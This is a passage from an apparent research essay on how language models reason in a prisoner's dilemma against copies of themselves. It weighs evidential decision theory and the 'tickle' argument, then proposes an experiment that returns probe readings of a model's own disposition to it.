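A p of 0.9 is worth $900,100 and a p of 0.1 is worth $100,900, so an evidential model choosing between them should take 0.9, which mostly leads to cooperation. But if the token is the act and the model already knows p, it should defect. The output-probability argument has a serious weakness because it screens off the part of the choice that chance decides, whereas the model's calculation settles p and has no influence on the random draw.

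A reading of a state earlier in the decision process, such as the description of Opus 4.6's belief about rewards, is closer to what Eells had in mind. It identifies something that counts in favour of an option and leaves the decision open. But such a reading may be inaccurate, and nobody has shown that any reading covers all the influences on a choice.

### An experiment

An experiment could measure how much correlation remains after a reading goes back to the model. It would need many versions of one model with different dispositions, because a single model with a fixed prompt has only one. Researchers could produce them by training copies to place different weights on some feature of the options. Each version would face a one-token choice in a prisoner's dilemma with a second copy of itself, and the researchers would do the following:

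1. Record each version's probability of cooperating without any reading.
2. Return a reading to some versions and a random number to others, and record the new probability of cooperating, p′.
3. Among versions that read the same message, calculate the variance of p′ divided by m(1 − m), where m is their average p′. This is the gap that remains.
4. Ask each version how likely its copy is to cooperate if it cooperates itself, and if it defects.

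The random numbers would show how much receiving any message changes the choice, as in Aoki and colleagues' third condition. The last step is necessary because the true gap could vanish while the model still treated its choice as a sign of what its copy would do, or the gap could remain when the model no longer did so. Running the experiment once with output probabilities as the reading and once with a probe's estimate of the trained weights would compare knowledge of a decision with knowledge of a motive. Since the software records p′ directly, the result's precision would depend mainly on the number of versions.

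No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. Aoki and colleagues returned readings to the model, but these had no bearing on a choice, and the probe studies read coming choices without returning them. Plunkett and colleagues' method of training a model to follow known, randomly selected weights could supply the versions of the model needed, and the smoker's threshold of 0.1 would be a reasonable first target.
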